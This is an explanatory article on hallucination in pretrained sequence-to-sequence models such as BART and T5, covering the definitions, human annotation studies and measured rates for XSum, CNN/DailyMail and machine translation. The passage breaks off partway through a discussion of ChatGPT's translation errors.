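# Hallucinated content in pretrained sequence-to-sequence language models, and how it is detected and measured

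## Encoder-decoder models and what counts as hallucination

A sequence-to-sequence language model turns one text into another, such as an article into a summary or a Chinese sentence into an English one. Some models of the same design turn recorded speech into a transcript. The input is called the *source*. These models sometimes write words that nothing in the source supports, which researchers call *hallucinations*. For example, a summary may name the wrong winner of an election, or a translation may contain an adverb that the original lacks. These errors are easy to miss because the surrounding text is usually fluent and on topic, and because most people read a summary instead of the article.

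The best-known models of this type are BART, from Facebook, and T5, from Google, both released in 2019. Their training has two stages. *Pretraining* uses large amounts of general text and is not specific to any task. *Fine-tuning* then uses pairs of texts for one task, each with a source and a human-written output, called the *reference*. Both stages affect what the model writes when the source does not specify something.

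### How an encoder-decoder model writes

BART and T5 are Transformers, neural networks whose main operation is attention. They split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, using weights that the network computes anew for each text.

The network has two halves. The encoder reads the whole source at once, so that each source token can draw on what stands before it and after it, and produces one vector per source token. The decoder writes the output from left to right, one token per step. At each step it applies self-attention to the tokens already written and *cross-attention* to the encoder's vectors. For output step $t$ and source position $j$, the cross-attention weight is

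$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here the network computes $q_t$ from the decoder's current state and $k_j$ from the encoder's vector for source token $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of $q_t$ and $k_j$. The weights over the source always add up to one, even when the next token does not depend on the source, so a large weight on a source word does not prove that the word determined the output.

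The decoder's last layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole output $y$ given a source $x$ is the product over its steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each factor depends on the source $x$ and the output so far, $y_{<t}$. The formula does not specify how much each one influences the prediction. For example, after "Prime Minister Boris", the token "Johnson" is very likely whatever the source contains.

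A *decoder-only* model, such as the GPT series, has no encoder and no cross-attention. The source is the beginning of the sequence that the model continues. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes the difference in terms of training: a translation model learns the probability of a target sentence given a source sentence, while a decoder-only model learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

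### Pretraining by filling gaps

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained BART by damaging documents and training the model to rebuild the originals. They compared several kinds of damage, including deleting tokens, rotating the document and shuffling its sentences. For the large version of BART, they combined sentence shuffling with their own method, text infilling, which replaces each selected span of text with a single mask token. Span lengths are drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 3 and can be zero, so the model has to predict how many tokens are missing, if any, as well as what they are. The researchers masked 30% of the tokens in each document.

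T5's task is similar, but the model writes only the missing pieces. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, removed 15% of the tokens and put a numbered marker in each gap. In their example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" becomes the input "Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week", and the correct output is "for inviting" for gap 1 and "last" for gap 2.

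Grammar and context nearly determine the first gap but not the second, where the original has "last" but "this" or "next" would fit as well. Over many such examples, the model minimizes its loss by giving each candidate the probability with which it occurs in sentences of that kind. Pretraining thus rewards the model for supplying plausible words that the input does not contain. The same holds for BART whenever a mask covers a name, a date or a number. Lewis and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where the damage destroys all information about the original, BART is equivalent to an ordinary language model. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) observes that a T5 model pretrained only on filling gaps has never been trained on an input without gaps, or with a natural text as its target.

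In summarization, filling a gap in this way is a mistake, so pretraining is a plausible cause of hallucination. But BART's pretraining also rewards faithful copying, because the model has to reproduce the whole document, including the 70% of tokens that remain visible. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger after fine-tuning.

BART can produce convincing unsupported text. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) used this ability to train a hallucination detector in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. They removed words from sentences, had BART fill the gaps without access to any source, and treated the new words as artificial hallucinations. An unplanned example appears in the original BART paper. Given an article about coral reefs off Fiji, a fine-tuned BART wrote a summary ending "according to a study in the journal Science". Lewis and colleagues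 noted that the source did not support the name of the journal.

### Fine-tuning and decoding

During fine-tuning the model receives a source and learns to assign high probability to the reference. The usual method is *teacher forcing*: at each step the decoder sees the earlier tokens of the reference, not tokens of its own choosing, and training adjusts the network to minimize

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

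where $y^*$ is the reference. Every token of the reference counts as correct, whether or not the source supports it. Raffel and colleagues used this objective for all of T5's tasks and told them apart by a short prefix in the input, such as "translate English to German:". Lewis and colleagues used a smoothed variant, which moves a tenth of the target probability away from the reference token and spreads it over the vocabulary.

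A fine-tuned model gives probabilities, and a separate *decoding* procedure uses them to produce a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but this can miss the most probable output as a whole. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an output with probability 0.30, although starting with B could have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping and extending several partial outputs at each step. Raffel and colleagues used greedy decoding in their baseline experiments. Lewis and colleagues kept five candidates for summarization and also blocked repeated three-word sequences. Both procedures select text by its probability, and neither separately checks it against the source.

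### XSum, CNN/DailyMail and ROUGE

XSum is one of two collections of news articles that recur throughout research on hallucination. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built it in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's journalist. Narayan and colleagues used this sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. Any detail that appears only in that sentence, such as a person's first name or the year of an event, is therefore in the reference but missing from the source.

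CNN/DailyMail has longer summaries that stay closer to the article's wording. It began as a question-answering dataset, and other researchers later adapted it for summarization. The table combines counts from Narayan and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues, and *Get To The Point* (2017), a paper on summarization models that copy words from the source.

| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Article-summary pairs | 226,711 | 312,084 |
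| Average article | 431 words | 781 tokens |
| Average summary | 23 words, 1 sentence | 56 tokens, 3.75 sentences |
| Summary words absent from the article | 36% | 17% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 83% | 54% |
| ROUGE-1 from copying the article's opening | 16.3 | 40.4 |
| ROUGE-1 of BART | 45.1 | 44.2 |

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with the reference and does not use the source. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

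On CNN/DailyMail, a program that copies the first three sentences comes within four points of BART. On XSum, copying the opening is nearly useless, and a model has to compose its own sentence. Good paraphrases also use new words, so new words are not hallucinations in themselves. But training on XSum gives a model far more practice in writing words that are not in the article.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic and factual hallucination

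The standard definitions come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A summary contains a hallucination if it has a span, meaning one or more consecutive words, that the source does not support. Paraphrases do not count, and neither does anything that a reader can infer from the source. Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds by where the material comes from:

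- An *intrinsic* hallucination uses material from the source but misrepresents it.
- An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the source does not contain.

Zhou and colleagues applied the definitions to machine translation. In their example, a translation contains the word "happily", which is extrinsic because no word in the original corresponds to it. The translation also has "Jerry" where it should have "Mike", which they class as intrinsic. Losing a single word can also produce an intrinsic hallucination, as when a source meaning "this is not a book" is translated as "this is a book". Merely leaving out material does not count as hallucination, however important the material is. Zhou and colleagues also note that the two kinds can overlap, and in their annotation they asked people only whether a word was hallucinated, not which kind it was.

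Either kind of hallucination can be true. A *factual* hallucination is a span that is correct about the world but that the source does not support. An output is *faithful* if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. For example, if a newspaper article gives the wrong date, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false, while a summary that silently corrects it contains a factual hallucination.

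Researchers disagree about whether factual hallucinations are a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve a summary, arguing that human writers also add background knowledge and that readers often want it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says they may improve a summary, and notes that little work had evaluated them explicitly. In practice, neither a person nor a program can tell a true addition from a false one by comparing the output with the source alone.

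The BART paper includes a sample summary of an article about power cuts by the utility PG&E. BART's summary placed the cuts in California, which Lewis and colleagues praised as a correct use of background knowledge. The same sentence says power was going off for "millions of customers", but the passage printed beside it gives nearly 800 thousand. Based on that passage, the number is an intrinsic hallucination, and the paper's discussion does not mention it.

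In work on chatbots and other large language models, "hallucination" now has a wider meaning. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. That definition covers a false statement copied faithfully from a source, which the 2020 definition excludes, so rates from the two lines of research are not directly comparable.

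### A worked example: the Goldsmith summaries

Maynez and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an XSum article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won the primary to become his party's candidate for mayor of London. According to the article, his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, the current mayor was Boris Johnson, and Goldsmith hoped to "reach out" to supporters of another party, UKIP. The reference is the opening line, in which the BBC announced that Goldsmith would contest the 2016 election for the Conservatives.

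Five systems summarized the article. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source, TConvS2S is a convolutional network, and TranS2S is an encoder-decoder Transformer. These three were not pretrained. GPT-Tuned is a pretrained decoder-only model. BertS2S is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder and decoder both start from the weights of BERT, a pretrained encoder.

| Text | Unsupported span | Kind | Reason |
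|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | "UKIP leader" | intrinsic | UKIP is in the article, but not as Goldsmith's party |
| PtGen | "Nigel" | extrinsic | the name is not in the article |
| PtGen | "elected as the new mayor" | intrinsic | Goldsmith had won a primary, not the election |
| TConvS2S | "Former London mayoral candidate" | intrinsic | Goldsmith was a current candidate |
| TranS2S | "Former London mayor", of Khan | intrinsic | Khan was the likely Labour candidate |
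| GPT-Tuned | "Goldwin" | extrinsic | no such politician exists |
| GPT-Tuned | "Labour's candidate" | intrinsic | Goldsmith stood for the Conservatives |
| GPT-Tuned | "2016" | extrinsic, factual | the year is correct but not in the article |
| BertS2S | none | | |
| Reference | "2016" | extrinsic, factual | the year is correct but not in the article |

Maynez and colleagues classify "Nigel", "Goldwin", "2016" and the two phrases with "former". They list the other three errors without classifying them, so the labels given here for those three follow from their definitions.

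The decoder probably produced "Nigel" because the leader of UKIP at the time was Nigel Farage, which made the name a likely next word after "UKIP leader" even without the article. One unsupported span apparently led to another. The phrase "former London mayoral candidate", which the article did not support either, shows that a statement can become true without becoming faithful to its source. It was false when the article appeared and became true in May 2016, when Goldsmith lost the election.

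The reference is also unfaithful, because it includes a year that the journalist knew but the remaining text does not give. A model trained on such references learns to add years.

The one faithful system summary gets the highest ROUGE score, but because of its word overlap with the reference rather than its faithfulness. BertS2S wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", and nine of these eleven words also occur in the sixteen-word reference. Its ROUGE-1 score is therefore 2 × 9 / (11 + 16), or 66.7%. PtGen's summary has a wrong first name, a wrong party and a wrong result, but still scores 45.7%. This score requires eight matches among its nineteen words, which is possible only if word endings are ignored, so that "elected" matches "election" and "mayor" matches "mayoral". The word "elected", part of the false claim that Goldsmith had won, therefore raised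 the score.

### Where encoder-decoder models are still in use

Modern large language models are almost exclusively decoder-only, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists T5, BART and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions) as less common now. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that the shift to decoder-only models did not rest on a careful comparison. They trained both types at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models made better use of computing power during pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran considerably more efficiently.

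The older encoder-decoder design is now used mainly for tasks that turn an input into a separate output. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) notes that the widely used Hugging Face software library still defaults to encoder-decoder models for translation and summarization. In speech recognition, OpenAI's Whisper pairs an encoder that reads audio with a decoder that writes text. Hugging Face's *uv-scripts/transcription*, a collection of transcription scripts, covers 102 languages with fine-tuned versions of Whisper. Encoder-decoder models are also used on small devices. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent in Windows* (2025) presents a 330-million-parameter encoder-decoder model that runs on the computer itself and powers an assistant in the Windows settings menu.

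Translation research is nevertheless moving away from encoder-decoder models, so methods that depend on cross-attention have to change. One of these, AlignAtt, uses cross-attention to decide when a simultaneous translation system has received enough input to continue. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) adapts it to Gemma 4, a decoder-only model from Google, by instead using a few selected self-attention heads that track the source.

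Google has also gone in the opposite direction, making encoder-decoder models from the decoder-only Gemma 2 (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025, *T5Gemma*). According to *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), the encoder and decoder both start with Gemma 2's weights. The encoder's attention then becomes bidirectional, the decoder gains cross-attention, and further pretraining adapts the whole model.

The successor, *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025), followed in December 2025. It comes in three sizes, with encoders and decoders of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters each, and accepts images as well as text. A single attention operation covers both the source and the output so far, and its weights sum to one across the two, so more weight on one leaves less for the other. Pretraining on text still consists of filling gaps, with five versions of the task. In the most demanding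 version, the model is given a quarter of a text and has to generate the rest.

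## Human annotation of summaries

Researchers count hallucinations by asking people to read a summary next to its source and mark what the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues did this for XSum in 2020. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and took five summaries of each: the reference and the outputs of PtGen, TConvS2S, TranS2S and BertS2S. They left out GPT-Tuned because it scored poorly on automatic metrics. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 summaries. The annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies. They labelled each unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic, under strict instructions to ignore the general quality of the summary.

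| Summaries from | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful | Unfaithful but factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| Reference | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% | not checked |

All figures are shares of 500 summaries. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word. Some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination, so the third column is smaller than the sum of the first two.

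The unanimity rule makes these rates conservative. For a follow-up study, Maynez and colleagues selected every system summary with at least one marked hallucination, a total of 1,869 out of 2,000, or 93%. The rates in the table correspond to only about 1,530, or 77%. The larger number probably includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked.

The references contain hallucinations more often than the BertS2S summaries do. Nearly all the hallucinations in the references are extrinsic, as the way XSum was built would suggest. But all four systems produced intrinsic hallucinations at more than twice the rate of the references, and each difference was statistically significant. Some of the hallucinations in the references are mild. For example, an article may mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, so a journalist who writes "President Obama"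 goes beyond the article.

The hallucinated summaries mostly read well. In a separate check, annotators saw only the summaries and marked incoherent words. They agreed that at least one word was incoherent in 9.5% of BertS2S's summaries, whereas 73.1% contained a hallucination.

### How many hallucinations were true

In the follow-up study, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each unfaithful summary, taken as a whole, was factual. A summary counted as factual only if there was evidence for everything in it and it did not contradict the article. Maynez and colleagues left out the reference summaries because they presumed them to be true. All three annotators accepted 7.8% of the 500 BertS2S summaries as unfaithful but factual, the highest figure of the four systems.

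The paper states that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, but its own counts give 89.3%. Hallucinations were factual in 7.8% of all BertS2S summaries, which is 10.7% of the 73.1% that contained a hallucination. The statement is true of the four systems combined, at 93%. The error may come from using the wrong denominator, because the paper also describes 6.6% of BertS2S's extrinsic hallucinations as factual, whereas the appendix gives 6.6% as a share of all 500 summaries.

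The 89.3% figure is a share of summaries, not of false spans, and one false detail was enough to fail a whole summary. For instance, GPT-Tuned's summary of the Goldsmith article correctly adds the year 2016 but would fail because of the wrong name "Goldwin". Summaries on which the annotators disagreed also count as not factual.

### Entities in BART summaries

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, judged each detail separately. They used an existing BART model to summarize 800 articles from the XSum test set, then extracted 2,838 named entities from the summaries, such as people, places, dates and numbers. Two of the authors and three graduate students first checked whether the article supported each entity. If it did not, they searched online for evidence, and they counted the entity as non-factual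 if they found nothing to prove or disprove it.

| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which the article mentions |
| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", a correct location that the article does not give |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", as the name of a café |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a man's home town, as the site of a power station |

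Of the 862 entities that BART added, 51% were true. Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual, but the share falls to 48% when the 55 intrinsic hallucinations are included.

This is far above the 10.7% for BertS2S. Several differences between the studies contribute to the gap, including the model used. In the 2020 study, which applied the same rules to every model, the share of unfaithful summaries that were factual ranged from 3% for PtGen to 11% for BertS2S, so a stronger model than BertS2S could well score higher.

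Results also depend on whether annotators judge single entities or whole summaries. If a summary has two added entities and each has a 51% chance of being true, both are true only 26% of the time, assuming independence. Counting entities also misses false statements that contain no wrong name, such as the statement in PtGen's summary that Goldsmith "has been elected".

Finally, the labelling rules differ. The 2020 study required three votes for a factual label and included intrinsic hallucinations, few of which were factual. Cao and colleagues' treatment of unverifiable entities lowers the factual share in their own results, so it cannot explain the gap. Measuring each effect would require applying both sets of rules to the same summaries.

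### Counting by summary, token or entity

Zhou and colleagues converted the 2020 annotations into a label for each token, so the same outputs now have two rates.

| System | Summaries with a hallucination | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3% | 46.1% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 52.9% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 46.7% |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 37.5% |

The rate for BertS2S falls by almost half. Changing only the unit would lower it further, because Zhou and colleagues also used a looser agreement rule. They counted a token as hallucinated if two of the three annotators had marked it, while the summary rates require all three.

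The choice of unit also changes the comparison between systems. BertS2S leads PtGen by 2.2 points when the unit is the summary and by 8.6 points when it is the token. PtGen has slightly fewer summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, but its marked spans are longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1 for BertS2S. As a result, the three annotators together marked 12,075 extrinsic words for PtGen and 9,302 for BertS2S.

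Token rates can overstate hallucination. Cao and colleagues point out that the annotators often marked an entire summary when it missed the meaning of the article. Any names in such a summary that the article supports then count as hallucinated.

A rough calculation shows how far the unit can separate two figures. BART's summaries contain 3.55 entities on average, and the article fails to support 32.3% of them. If these errors were independent, the share of summaries with at least one would be

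$$1 - (1 - 0.323)^{3.55} \approx 0.75$$

In practice, errors probably cluster in certain summaries, which would make the share of summaries with an error smaller. Still, we can't conclude that BART is more than twice as reliable as BertS2S, because BART's 32% is a share of entities and BertS2S's 73% is a share of summaries.

### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because its single-sentence summaries are easier to annotate. They argued that hallucination found there must also affect datasets with longer summaries, where the task is harder. Later annotation confirms that hallucination occurs on CNN/DailyMail, but at a much lower rate.

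In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), annotators found factual errors in 92% of the system summaries from XSum and 43% of those from CNN/DailyMail. PtGen had errors in over 96% of its XSum summaries but only 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it can copy more of the article. BertS2S had the lowest error rate on XSum, 83%, which was about ten points above its rate in the 2020 study. BART had errors in 27% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries.

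*FEQA* (2020) also had annotators judge the same types of model on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. BERTSum, a summarizer built on the pretrained BERT, was less faithful when trained on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the article, while those trained on XSum more often added information that wasn't in it.

These comparisons change the articles along with the training data. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, kept the articles the same. They ran versions of BART and PEGASUS (an encoder-decoder model pretrained specifically for summarization) trained on one dataset or the other on the same 13,660 newswire texts. The texts were variants of 683 articles in which the researchers had replaced people's first names, titles and pronouns. A program then checked each summary for people who did not appear in the text.

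| Model | People named per summary | Share absent from the source | Absent people per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.97 | 4.7% | 4.5 |
| BART, XSum | 0.27 | 51.3% | 13.8 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.87 | 3.3% | 2.9 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.22 | 33.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 1.79 | 1.2% | 2.2 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. XSum training makes BART eleven times worse when measured by the share of names, but three times worse when measured per summary, because XSum summaries name fewer people.

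A manual check of 140 summaries from all the models found that 13 of the 40 names the program had tagged as unsupported did have support in the text. That error rate is too small to explain the difference between 4.7% and 51.3%. The paper's main "entity hallucination" score instead measures whether the invented people are disproportionately of one gender.

Many of the names can be traced to their source. The XSum version of BART named Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times, although the articles it summarized came from the *Wall Street Journal* and the Xinhua news agency. It often began summaries with a stock phrase about "our series of letters" and then credited the text to a columnist.

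### T5, PEGASUS and more recent models

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) reports human ratings for T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, after fine-tuning on XSum. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries and answered "no" if anything in it deviated even slightly from the article. Only 27.3% of the ratings for T5-XXL and 23.6% for the reference summaries were positive. The corresponding figures in the 2020 study were 26.9% for BertS2S and 23.1% for the references. The studies used different counting rules, so the close match is partly luck, but in both the fine-tuned model was only slightly more faithful than its references.

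T5-XXL did much better in *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 summaries with human ratings, where raters found 65% of the model's summaries fully attributable to the source. The smaller T5-Base reached 59%, or 41% when its fine-tuning stopped after 250 steps. The material differed, since the English part of the collection includes how-to guides as well as BBC news. The raters were also full-time staff with their own training examples, and may have been more lenient about small deviations.

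In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), human annotators evaluated long-document summaries by various versions of BART and PEGASUS. On average, 35% of the summaries of scientific papers and 81% of the summaries of government reports were inconsistent. The lowest rates, both from PEGASUS, were 21% and 60%. Annotators rated PEGASUS considerably more consistent than BART, although their ROUGE scores were close.

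For summaries of chat conversations, *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) reports the opposite ranking. BART made fewer errors than PEGASUS, with a mistake in 24.0% of its sentences. GPT-3, a decoder-only model, had the highest rate, at 58.7%. Two variants of BART had better ROUGE scores than BART but produced more sentences with errors.

Results from recent annotation projects are hard to compare with these rates because the designs differ. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, combines nine test sets with human span labels, including 2,000 summaries from the 2020 study and the 750 summaries by ten large language models in FaithBench (2025). FaithBench's annotators sorted spans into questionable, benign and unwanted, so any overall rate depends on whether the first two groups count. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a study of clinical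 note summaries, people compared two summaries and rated the severity of hallucination in each from 1 to 5. These ratings show which system is better, but not what share of its summaries is unfaithful.

The Llama-2 result above is the closest to a direct comparison with a chat model, but Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the count covers only people's names. The result also reflects differences in training data as much as differences between models, because Llama-2 was simply asked for a summary and was not fine-tuned on XSum references.

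### How well annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each word faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic (Maynez and colleagues) | κ = 0.67 to 0.73 |
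| The same annotations, hallucinated or not (Zhou and colleagues) | κ ≈ 0.8 |
| Unfaithful summary factual or not (Maynez and colleagues) | κ = 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Label of each entity (Cao and colleagues) | κ = 0.81 |
| Whole summary attributable or not (*SEAHORSE*) | α = 0.47, 73% of pairs |
| Whole summary attributable or not (Roit and colleagues) | all three raters agree on 60% |

The first two rows suggest that some of the disagreement was about the kind of hallucination rather than whether there was one. Agreement is clearly lower when people judge whether the source supports a whole summary. The last two rows are equivalent. When three people answer yes or no and split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so unanimity on 60% of summaries means that 73% of all pairs agree and that a second rater would disagree with the first over a quarter of the time.

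Harder material lowers agreement further. In *FEQA*, annotators agreed less about summaries from XSum than about the more extractive ones from CNN/DailyMail.

Researchers must also decide how to turn several opinions into one label. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that DiverSumm, a collection of annotated summaries, counts only a 5 as faithful where the original annotators scored consistency from 1 to 5. A summary with a 4 therefore gets the same label as one with a 1. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a second round of human annotation can substantially change the results of an evaluation.

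### Whether a true addition is a fault

Cao and colleagues, like Maynez and colleagues, accept true additions that improve a summary. In one of their examples, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", while BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are both correct, and they help a reader who does not know who he is.

Roit and colleagues take the stricter view. They examined 39 summaries that raters had rejected, all from a version of T5 with extra training for consistency. In 28, the fault was a local addition, typically a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He was an ambassador, but the article did not mention his job. Roit and colleagues hold that the model should not have added it. *AgenticSum* applies an even stricter rule to clinical notes, where every statement needs explicit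 and unambiguous support. This rule would exclude some inferences that the 2020 definition allows.

Cao and colleagues found that an entity BART adds to a news summary is about as likely to be false as true, and readers cannot tell which from the sentence alone. BART adds what is usual, which can be wrong because news often reports unusual events. Steen and Markert found that the XSum version of BART tended to describe women who received a powerful post as the first woman to hold it. Its summaries used "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. The researchers had assigned the genders of the people in these articles themselves, so any correct "first woman" claim would have been a coincidence.

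The strict rule is also easier to apply consistently, because annotators need only the source. To judge truth, they have to search for evidence, and the answer can change with time or with what is online. This favours using strict faithfulness as the basic measure and labelling truth separately for those who want to allow useful background.

Accepting true additions lowers the share of faulty summaries from 73.1% to 65.3% for BertS2S. The effect is large for BART, where the share of faulty entities falls from 32.3% to 16.8%.

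## Rates in translation, dialogue, table description and speech transcription

A translation should contain everything in the source and nothing else, so a model has less room to add material than it does in a summary. Translation researchers also tend to define hallucination more narrowly, which lowers their counts further.

### Detached and oscillatory translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, count a translation as hallucinated only if its content is detached from the source. They treat a wrong name or date as an ordinary translation error. "Jerry" in place of "Mike", which Zhou and colleagues class as a hallucination, would therefore not count. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination:

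- A *detached* translation is mostly fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source.
- An *oscillatory* translation wrongly repeats a word or phrase.

In one fully detached translation, a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another source sentence was a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm, and the model wrote that the hotel was in the centre of Stockholm, near the train station. Guerreiro and colleagues call this strongly detached because only the city is right. In the oscillatory example, a definition became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

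To collect such cases, they trained a standard Transformer, without pretraining, on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs. They translated the remaining third and filtered out badly matched pairs, which left about 1.3 million. Because a random sample would have contained very few hallucinations, they scored all the translations with several automatic detectors and took the 250 worst by each, plus 250 drawn from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations.

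| Label | Translations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60.0% |
| Translation error | 1,073 | 31.4% |
| Fully detached | 118 | 3.5% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 2.6% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 2.5% |

Hallucinations make up 8.6% of the corpus, but this overstates their prevalence because the detectors selected the most suspicious translations. The 294 hallucinations found among 1.3 million translations give a lower bound of 0.02%, or about one in 4,400, since the selection may have missed some. Earlier studies reported rates of 0.2% to 2% on text similar to the training data, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected their model's rate to be near the lower end. At 0.2%, the corpus would contain only about one in nine of the model's hallucinations.

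### Languages with little training data

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied languages with far fewer training examples than the German-English model, which had millions. They tested three sizes of M2M-100, an encoder-decoder model that translates directly between 100 languages and was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. They also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 (a method called distillation). The test material was Wikipedia text in 32 languages, which the models translated into and out of English.

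The researchers counted hallucinations with two automatic detectors. One flagged translations that the source had influenced very little, and the other flagged repeated four-word sequences. The researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so the detectors probably missed some cases.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, mean | High-resource, mean |
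|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

"Low-resource" means that little training data exists for the language. The mean hallucination rate across the 16 low-resource directions is far above the median, so a few directions with very high rates account for most of the hallucinations. The large model has rates of about 2% or less in half of these directions, but each of the four models hallucinated at least once in 14 or more of the 16.

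The models hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it, at rates of 6.2% and 1.8% respectively for the small model. Some pairs without English had much higher rates, and the medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. Rates were not consistently higher on medical texts about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest this is because the models' web data already covered many subjects.

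The type of hallucination also varies with the language. Detached translations are more common in low-resource languages, and oscillatory ones are more common in other languages. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. Different models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated source texts, and the researchers found exact copies of those sentences in the web data used to build the training set.

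ChatGPT, a decoder-only model not trained specifically for translation, made different errors. The researchers used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They couldn't measure its ordinary hallucination rate because the detector for detached translations needs access to a model's internal values, so they ran two indirect tests instead.

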